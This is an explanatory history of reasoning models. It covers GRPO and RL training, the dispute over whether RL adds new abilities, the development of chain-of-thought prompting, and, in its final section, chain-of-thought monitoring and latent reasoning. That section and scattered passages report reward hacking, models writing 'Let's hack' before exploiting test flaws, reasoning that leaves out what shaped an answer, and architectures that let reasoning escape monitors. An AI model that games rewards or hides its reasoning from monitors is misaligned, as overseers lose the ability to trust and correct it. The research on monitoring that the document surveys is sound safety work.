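The base model had also seen more reasoning than the phrase "pure reinforcement learning" suggests. Its pretraining text included much mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether those answers mattered, DeepSeek-AI applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released before o1. It then solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version. The improvement therefore did not require text copied from reasoning models.

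### How GRPO scores a group of answers

PPO normally needs a value model, a second network that predicts the reward and is often about as large as the language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it by comparing each answer with the others to the same question. If an answer receives reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

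Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits like those of PPO.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

- correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
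- wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would rise to 2.65, so a rare success has more influence on the update than a common one.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that question. The same happens if all eight are correct. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%. Like earlier RL for translation, the method depends on a starting model that already succeeds sometimes.

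This may help to explain why DeepSeek-AI's first attempts failed. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve on the AIME, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek-AI saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B later improved too, so size cannot be the whole explanation. That model's specialised training in mathematics probably helped. A laboratory that had tried the recipe only on a small general model would have recorded a failure.

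The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less. In a smaller test, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning.

### What failed at DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes failed attempts with step scores and tree search. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. A learned step-scorer also led to reward hacking, and retraining it complicated the whole process. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that such scorers ranked finished answers well, but found that in large-scale RL the benefit did not justify the extra computing.

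The researchers modeled their tree search on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so they limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a value model to judge partial answers, but they could not train one accurate enough for the system to keep improving.

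DeepSeek-AI cautioned that these failures did not prove the approaches unworkable, and rStar-Math supports that caution. Both ideas have survived in narrower roles. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) surveys search as a way to find better answers after training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), final-answer rewards are easy to collect but do not locate the mistake, while step rewards are more informative but harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified.

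### Why opinion changed so quickly

R1 had an open recipe and downloadable parameters, and other groups soon built on it. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential" on RL for language models in 2025. According to Interconnects, one reason for the speed was that open-source software for RLHF was already stable, whereas researchers who tried to copy ChatGPT in 2023 had lacked both tools and data. By March 2025, jbetker was describing pretraining followed by general RL as the new paradigm, and noted that training on mathematics and programming also improved results in law, biology and economics.

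The reward had also changed, from people's subjective preferences to answers that a program can check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* draws the same contrast. With checkable answers, DeepSeek-AI could train for thousands of steps. It limited the part of training that used a learned reward model for general helpfulness to 400 steps, because longer runs risked reward hacking.

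Small models gained more from imitating a larger model trained with RL than from RL itself. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on answers from R1, and it solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with RL. Once one laboratory had done large-scale RL, others could get much of the benefit by training on its model's answers.

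### Does RL add ability?

Researchers soon disagreed about whether RL had taught models anything new. Some held that pretraining supplies the ability and RL makes the model use it more reliably, while others held that RL can create abilities the base model lacks.

Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

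pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a whole benchmark, researchers average this over the problems. RL can raise pass@1 and still lower pass@k, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but the base model is better given 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

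Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), their study showed that standard RLVR often improved pass@1 but did not increase the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Given many attempts, the base models outperformed the trained ones in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range.

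The survey also describes a proof by Davis and Recht (2025) that algorithms in this family cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. The GRPO calculation shows the same limit for a single question. But a model trains on many questions, and what it learns from the easier ones may enable it to answer a harder one.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Choshen and colleagues had improved a translation system with a reward that carried no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar but much larger effect in reasoning. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by about 29 percentage points, but rewarding answers at random raised it by 21, and rewarding wrong answers by 24.

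"Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al., 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math models with random or incorrect rewards improved their math scores, and traced much of the gain to a habit the models already had. They often solved problems by writing out code without running it, and these solutions were more likely to be correct. Training made the habit more common, whatever the reward. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, which were pretrained differently.

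The experiment is good evidence that RL can draw out a skill the model already has, and a reason to be cautious about studies that use only Qwen models. Correct rewards still gave the largest gain, and what worked for one model family often failed in others, so the experiment does not show that rewards never matter.

### Evidence for new abilities

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier RL runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of pass@k tests, including some tasks where the starting model failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already learned to imitate R1, so the result shows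 what RL added to a reasoning model rather than to a base model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers another explanation for falling pass@k, which is that repeated training on problems the model can already solve narrows its range of approaches. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. During ordinary RL, the model also became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, including problems from a benchmark held out of training.

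*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that both sides could be partly right. When a solution needs many steps, the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, and pass@256 is below 0.4%. If RL raises the rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts, and pass@256 is nearly 100%. The model can now solve a problem that looked impossible for it, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

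Results published since July 2026 are still mixed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that current RLVR can destroy coverage that the base model had. It proposes a way to preserve that coverage but does not claim to create new solutions. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studies a different task, rating image quality, and finds that the RL-trained models beat their base models at every number of attempts. The larger RL-trained model mostly wrote reasoning that its base model would rarely produce. The effect of RL may therefore depend on the task.

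### What would settle the dispute

Better measurements would remove part of the disagreement. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. An experiment that selects "unsolvable" problems therefore has to run the base model again as a control.

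Lucky guesses can inflate large-k scores and make a base model look more capable than it is. These scores count a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. Proofs and programs with thorough tests are much harder to guess.

A convincing experiment would use a base model with fully documented pretraining data and a set of problems that the model fails in many thousands of attempts. After a long RL run on other problems, the trained model would have to solve a good share of the original set with sound reasoning, while the base model failed again. This result could still come from old skills becoming more reliable, because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. To distinguish this from a new skill, researchers would also need to measure the individual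 steps.

How evaluators should test for safety depends on what RL does to a model. If RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, evaluators can discover much of what the trained model will do by sampling the base model many times. If RL adds abilities, or makes long chains of steps reliable, they have to test again as RL proceeds.

### How far RL scales

Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to RL training runs. The curves imply that adding compute eventually stops helping unless the developer changes the method, the tasks or the base model. Many of the design choices they tested affected how quickly a run approached its performance ceiling more than they affected the ceiling itself.

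In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the two charts OpenAI had published for o1. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking at answer time would require about 10,000 times as much RL training. This is a rough reading of one company's charts, and later training methods may be more efficient. Still, it suggests that the first large gains from RL took relatively little compute because laboratories had used so little RL before.

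In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticised RL's learning signal, comparing RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". He was describing an old problem, that RL gives a whole answer one score, wrong turns included, whereas a person would review which parts had helped. He still thought RL was better than the imitation methods before it.

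R1-Zero's training allows a rough estimate of how little information this kind of feedback provides. If each of its 5.3 million answers was simply marked right or wrong, the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. R1, its successor, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of questions from a 2024 competition, so a right-or-wrong mark would provide at most one bit for all the tokens in an answer. Karpathy's comparison to a straw is accurate, but as with InstructGPT, a small amount of feedback was enough to change a well-pretrained model a great deal.

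RL's share of training has grown since R1-Zero, which used less than 4% as much computing for RL as for pretraining. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with RL at the scale of pretraining. The public evidence supports the claim that RL has become a major part of training, but not a specific percentage for the leading models in 2026, because the companies that make them rarely publish how they divide their computing. Open models provide only some of this information. The K2 Team, for example, gave the length of K2-Horizon's RL stage in days, which are a poor measure of computing when stages use different numbers of chips.

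## Chain of thought, from overlooked prompt to training target, 2017–2024

Reasoning models such as R1-Zero depend on a written chain of thought, an idea several years older than they are. Researchers trained networks on written reasoning as early as 2017, and GPT-3 users were prompting for it in 2020. Before 2020 the models were too weak to make much use of written steps, and for about eighteen months afterwards few academics noticed that this had changed. Outright rejection of the idea is hard to find in the record, although a common story holds that experts dismissed it until outsiders proved them wrong. The journalist Alex Reisner told a version of that story in The Atlantic in April 2026, under the title "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'".

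### Written solutions as training data

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues tried to solve multiple-choice algebra questions like those in graduate admission tests. Their system could not learn from questions and answers alone because there were too many possible calculations to search. So they collected about 100,000 problems, each with a rationale, a written solution that leads to the answer in small steps. Some came from exam websites, and crowdworkers wrote the rest.

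The model was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no pretraining. It wrote a rationale, using built-in operations such as multiplication to compute numbers, and then chose one of five options. It answered 36.4% of the test questions correctly, while standard networks trained on the same rationales scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing. Most of the problems the model solved needed only one or two operations, and Ling and colleagues called longer rationales an unsolved problem. A leading language conference accepted the work, but the researchers lacked a model that could already handle some language and arithmetic.

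### What GPT-3's users found in 2020

GPT-3 was such a model, but it had done poorly at most multiplication in OpenAI's tests. According to Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, users of OpenAI's API and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, discovered in July 2020 that they could improve its arithmetic by setting up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 could then solve arithmetic problems that it failed when asked directly.

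In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, one of these users, Zachary Robertson, described trying to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. Robertson asked GPT-3 to explain the procedure, corrected it, and then ran two copies, one to return the first item on the list and one to keep the running total. This worked for small numbers but less well for large ones, and Robertson admitted nearly quitting several times. One reader warned that the demonstrations that spread would tend to be those where the person's own contribution was hardest to see. Another reader tried the same opening prompt and got nothing useful.

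Those doubts were reasonable, since a transcript does not give a success rate. But failed attempts were also weak evidence. Gwern argued in *GPT-3* that although a good prompt can prove that a model has an ability, failure with a bad prompt does not prove that the ability is missing.

Enthusiasts knew the discovery well, and Gwern lists several later rediscoveries by academic groups, so it is fair to say that most academics neglected it. Reisner's word "invented" is fair if it refers to prompting a general model, though Ling and colleagues had trained a network to write out its steps three years earlier. Reisner also describes today's reasoning models as copies of the gamers' trick, which leaves out the RL that makes them much better than a prompted model.

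### Prompts and scratchpads in print, 2021

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought the users' methods into the academic literature in 2021. They credited Robertson and others, and suggested prompts such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." Their paper appeared among the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, where few language model developers would have looked for it. When Google researchers made chain-of-thought prompting famous a year later, they cited the paper for how much results vary with the prompt, not for its advice to split problems into steps.

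Other researchers went back to training. In *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, Recchia (2021) fine-tuned the open model GPT-Neo on worked examples of long division. An earlier transformer trained on two million examples had found the correct remainder less than 40% of the time. The smallest GPT-Neo, with about 125 million parameters, passed 80% after training on 200 demonstrations.

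In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. The tasks included long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of Python programs. A model with 137 billion parameters answered 31.8% of polynomial problems correctly after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 50.7% after fine-tuning with the steps included. Writing out the steps gave the model more tokens to get right, but Nye and colleagues noted that each token was easier to predict.

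*Show Your Work* came out at a workshop, which usually draws a smaller audience than the main conference. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) treats it as a forerunner of chain of thought that focused particularly on programs. The idea spread quickly within Google. The chain-of-thought paper followed two months later, and its acknowledgements thank four of the scratchpad researchers.

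### The experiments of 2022

Many researchers believed that making models larger would not help much with reasoning. DeepMind's tests of Gopher had supported this, since performance on reasoning tasks often improved little with size. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this conclusion depended on asking models for the answer straight away.

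One of their examples is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved problem with only its answer, the model replied that 27 apples were left. When the solved problem included its working, the model wrote

- 23 − 20 = 3
- 3 + 6 = 9

and gave the correct answer, 9. Nothing about the model had changed between the two attempts.

The main experiments used eight solved problems in the prompt, with or without written steps. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that OpenAI had released in 2021:

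| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 series (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

When it wrote out its steps, PaLM slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model to check the answers.

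All the models in the table with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out steps. They produced fluent text that did not follow logically, and often did not reach an answer. A reader of the LessWrong post *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need* saw the same thing after trying that phrase on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which made up three numbers and added them together. Anyone who had tested the idea on GPT-2 in 2019 would probably have concluded, correctly for that model, that written steps did harm.

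Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their own results suggest that it was less sharp, since written steps tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. Training data evidently mattered as well as size. GPT-3 scored more than three times as high as LaMDA with written steps, though the two models were of similar size. The version of GPT-3 they used had probably received InstructGPT's additional training. The best result, 63.1%, came from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code.

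Wei and colleagues tested other explanations using the largest LaMDA model. To check whether the extra tokens helped simply by giving the model more computation, they replaced the steps in the examples with a row of dots. The model scored 6.4%, about the same as for direct answers. They also put the steps after the answer, to check whether the steps helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, and it scored 6.1%. Asking for only an equation gave 5.4%, apparently because the problems were too wordy to turn into an equation in one step.

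On Ling and colleagues' algebra questions, PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 35.8% with written steps, almost the same as the small LSTM had scored in 2017. The LSTM had needed 100,000 training problems, while PaLM was given four examples in its prompt. General pretraining had removed the need for a large collection of solutions, but PaLM still got most of the questions wrong.

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google dropped the examples and simply added "Let's think step by step" after each question. They used the same version of GPT-3 as Wei and colleagues. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They also tried the sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had suggested, which scored 72.2% on MultiArith, so a prompt nearly as good had been in print for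 over a year. Kojima and colleagues added a measurement on a standard benchmark, and they had a better-trained model to test.

Both 2022 papers gained recognition quickly. NeurIPS accepted them that year, and by March 2023 *A Survey of Large Language Models* presented the method as an ordinary part of using a language model.

### Why written steps help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Within a layer, the calculations for all tokens can run in parallel, so only the layers have to run one after another. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from layer 41 or above. GPT-3 therefore computes the next token in at most 96 sequential steps, however long or difficult the question is.

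Writing a token gets around this limit. The program feeds the token back in at the first layer, so a result that took the whole stack to compute becomes an input to the next pass. Suppose a problem needs 300 operations, each depending on the one before, and a layer can do one of them. A model with 96 layers cannot answer in one pass, but if it writes down a result after every 50 operations, it can finish with six written results.

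This also explains why the dots did not help. They gave the model more positions at which to compute, but every dot is the same token regardless of what the model has computed, so the dots carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues at Peking University made the argument precise for transformers with a fixed number of layers. They proved that, under a widely held assumption about the limits of parallel computation, a model that must answer immediately cannot handle ever longer arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A model of constant size can handle both if it writes out the steps.

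William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal then showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the problem's length, the model gains very little. If it can grow polynomially, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical algorithms.

These theorems concern which calculations a model can perform with some setting of its weights. As with exclusive-or and the multilayer network, they do not guarantee that training will find that setting. They also apply to problems of unlimited length, and a large model may have enough layers to answer a short problem directly.

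Serial computation alone doesn't explain why small models got worse. Gwern's explanation is that the chances of getting each step right multiply, so small models make too many errors per step to gain much. A weak model might even do better by guessing.

Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 did not write out steps unprompted because people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate that text answers immediately. If that is right, GPT-3 lacked the behaviour because of its training data, and more training could add it.

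### Objections at the time

Some critics saw chain of thought as a prompting trick that depended on lucky wording. When Wei and colleagues had three people write steps for the same eight problems in their own styles, all three versions at least doubled LaMDA's score on GSM8K. But on a task that involved tracking coin flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. When the researchers wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, but the model solved the task perfectly with a third researcher's prompt. So the benefit was real for arithmetic, but its size could depend on the wording. This objection mattered much less once developers trained models to write steps without special prompts.

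A better-supported complaint was that the method helped with little besides mathematics and logic. In September 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, written steps raised scores by an average of about 14 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12 on mathematics, 7 on logic and less than one on everything else. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

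The 2022 results had already suggested the same thing. On a test of everyday common sense, written steps raised PaLM's score by less than two points and lowered GPT-3's by six. On arithmetic problems with a single operation, they didn't improve PaLM's score, since it was already right 94% of the time. This is roughly what the serial explanation predicts, because recalling a fact needs few dependent steps.

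Sprague and colleagues measured what prompting could get from models trained mostly to imitate text. Their finding is good evidence about that, and it gave users a reason not to pay for long answers to simple questions. It could not show how much a model would gain from being trained to reason at length. OpenAI announced o1, which was trained this way, in the same month.

The most serious objection for safety was that the written steps might not have caused the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 prompts with a hint that should not have mattered. In one version, the user said they thought a particular option was correct. In another, the right answer to every example in the prompt was option A. On 13 tasks, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models wrote plausible arguments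 for the wrong option, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the hint.

In 2017, Ling and colleagues thought their rationales were more faithful than explanations a system gives after answering, because the system derived its answer from the rationale. Wei and colleagues more cautiously described chain of thought as a window into the model's behaviour, but left open how well it matched the model's underlying computation. They also found that nearly all of LaMDA's correct answers on GSM8K came with sound reasoning, and warned that this was much less likely for multiple-choice questions, where a model can easily be right by chance.

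One reply to Turpin and colleagues is that models clearly rely on written steps to some extent in arithmetic, since the benefit disappeared when the steps came after the answer. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this reliance directly in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The model's answer usually changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models often relied on the text less, perhaps because they could already answer without it.

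The two sets of results are compatible. If a problem needs more serial steps than the model has layers, part of the calculation has to happen in the text. The text can still leave out a hint that affected the answer. If the model could have answered directly, the text may only be a justification.

Whether chain of thought counts as "reasoning" is a separate dispute, which Wei and colleagues explicitly left open. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) still called the science unsettled two months after an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

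### From prompting for steps to training on them

Wei and colleagues thought that fine-tuning models on written reasoning might be too expensive, because people would have to write so much of it. They mentioned synthetic data as a possible way out, and other researchers were already trying it. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google introduced STaR, which works as follows:

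1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to each training problem.
2. A program keeps the solutions that end in the right answer.
3. For the problems the model got wrong, the program supplies the answer as a hint, and the model tries to write steps that lead to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the successful solutions, then repeat the process with the improved model.

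"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" used GPT-J, the same model that had made up three numbers for the LessWrong reader. Trained to write out its reasoning, GPT-J scored 10.7% on GSM8K, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone. On commonsense questions it scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for answers alone and 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. Small models could therefore benefit from written steps if they were trained to write them, and the apparent size threshold applied only to prompting.

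STaR's second step checks only the final answer, so it also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. The third step makes this more likely, because the model is given the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. Later that year, DeepMind found the same problem when it compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers.

Developers soon included written reasoning in general post-training. In October 2022, Google researchers reported that fine-tuning PaLM on many ordinary tasks damaged its ability to reason in steps, and that adding nine datasets with written reasoning prevented this. According to Gwern, training on such text was standard by 2023. OpenAI then used large-scale RL to train o1's chain of thought, so that the model wrote out its steps whether or not the user asked.

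## Monitoring written reasoning, and the move towards hidden reasoning, 2025–2026

Training models to write long chains of thought gave safety researchers new text to study. A reasoning model might write thousands of words before it acted, some of them describing what it was about to do. By 2025 researchers were building a safety agenda on that text. The agenda depended on the assumption that leading models would keep doing their hard thinking in words. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can do far more reasoning without writing it out than earlier models could.

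### The case for reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. A developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. The paper's 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

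Part of the argument is that when developers train reasoning models with RL on checkable tasks, they usually score only the final result, so the reasoning, unlike the answers, is under no direct pressure to look harmless. It may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models had written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test.

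A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues put more weight on need than on habit, and their argument from need has three steps:

1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning.
2. A transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing intermediate results as text.
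3. Pretraining on human writing leaves models using words in roughly their ordinary sense, so people can follow the text.

Any of these could fail. Korbak and colleagues called the first an open question, since some dangerous actions require little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with high-stakes work. The second is true of the transformer, but a different design could make it false. The third holds only if training doesn't change the language the model reasons in. Even if all three hold, a model could write harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. The researchers therefore proposed monitoring as an extra layer of safety and warned against treating harmless-looking reasoning as proof that a model is safe.

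This modest claim is also compatible with much of the earlier evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. A monitor can work from an incomplete record if it includes enough to catch a model planning something harmful.

### Why the opportunity was fragile, and what developers were to do

Korbak and colleagues expected that ordinary engineering decisions could destroy this opportunity:

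- Much more RL on final answers could let the reasoning drift away from readable English, because human-written examples would no longer hold it there.
- Developers might score the reasoning itself, for instance for brevity, valid steps or inoffensive style, and so teach the model to write what scores well.
- Rewarding attractive final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
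- New architectures could let models reason in their internal numbers.

They asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and weigh the results when training and releasing models. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning should explain why in the system card.

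They accepted that scoring the reasoning might improve a model's behavior enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. They also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because companies embarrassed by what users saw could train it to look respectable.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability and control

OpenAI took up the request for tests with a suite introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and the paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tasks the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer. In others only a few routes lead to a solution, and the monitor has to identify which one the first model took. A third group covers results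 researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. On these tests, longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those limited to actions and final outputs.

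In a second set of tests, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) measured whether models could control their reasoning. For *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, they paired each problem with a rule about the reasoning, such as thinking about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in 2.7% of its chains of thought and 61.9% of its final answers. Larger models had more control, but models had less control after more RL and when they thought for longer.

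In March 2026 OpenAI called these low scores good news, because a model that can't follow an explicit instruction about its reasoning might also be unable to disguise that reasoning. The inference was sensible, but it was based on the models of early 2026. The finding that RL reduced models' control over their reasoning was especially reassuring because laboratories were using more and more RL, but it did not hold for Astra.

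### Latent reasoning, from Coconut to recurrent depth

A transformer's last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, which the program uses to pick the next token. The program feeds only that token back into the first layer, so most of the information in the vector is lost. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most about 16 bits of information, whereas the vector in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

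In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". During the reasoning stage, Coconut feeds the model's internal vector back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a word. After a set number of these steps, the model writes its answer in text. To train it, Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time.

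Starting from GPT-2, Coconut solved 34.1% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 42.9% for written steps and 16.5% for answering directly. On a logic task that rewards keeping several possibilities open, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. So in 2024 latent reasoning could beat text on some problems but did worse on ordinary arithmetic, and these results came from a very small model. Coconut was also awkward to train because each vector depends on the one before it, so the positions can't all be processed at once as they can with written solutions.

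Recurrent depth puts the loop inside the computation of a single token. In a model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in February 2025, two opening layers turn the input into a vector e. The same four layers then run again and again, updating a second vector s:

s ← R(e, s)

Here R stands for the four repeated layers. Two closing layers turn s into a token. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. This design appeals commercially because developers get more computation from a smaller, cheaper model. The model still writes a readable token after each set of loops, but it has less need to write down intermediate results.

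### Opaque serial depth

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way of comparing such designs in 2026. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of dependent computing steps that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Counting a layer as one step, which is a simplification because a layer contains several operations in sequence, gives these figures:

| Design | What the program feeds back in place of text | Layers between readable tokens |
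|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with 96 layers | nothing | 96 |
| Geiping's model, 32 repetitions | output of the repeated layers | 132 |
| Coconut with 12 layers, 6 internal steps | output of the last layer | 84 |
| Coconut with 12 layers, 1,000 internal steps | output of the last layer | 12,012 |

A model with recurrent depth can therefore be less opaque than a conventional model with many more layers, depending on how many times its loop runs. If a model could reason in vectors with no fixed limit, the second step of Korbak and colleagues' argument would no longer apply to it.

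Opaque serial depth gives only an upper limit, so two trained models with the same depth may differ greatly in how much useful reasoning they do within it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm that followed. "Neuralese" is researchers' nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, objected that OpenAI was making models harder to monitor soon after OpenAI models were involved in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that better monitoring might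 have prevented.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied the press report that Astra uses recurrent depth, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being able to reason internally without limit. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a comparison with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be more useful, and Pachocki gave no figure for Sol. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as Sol.

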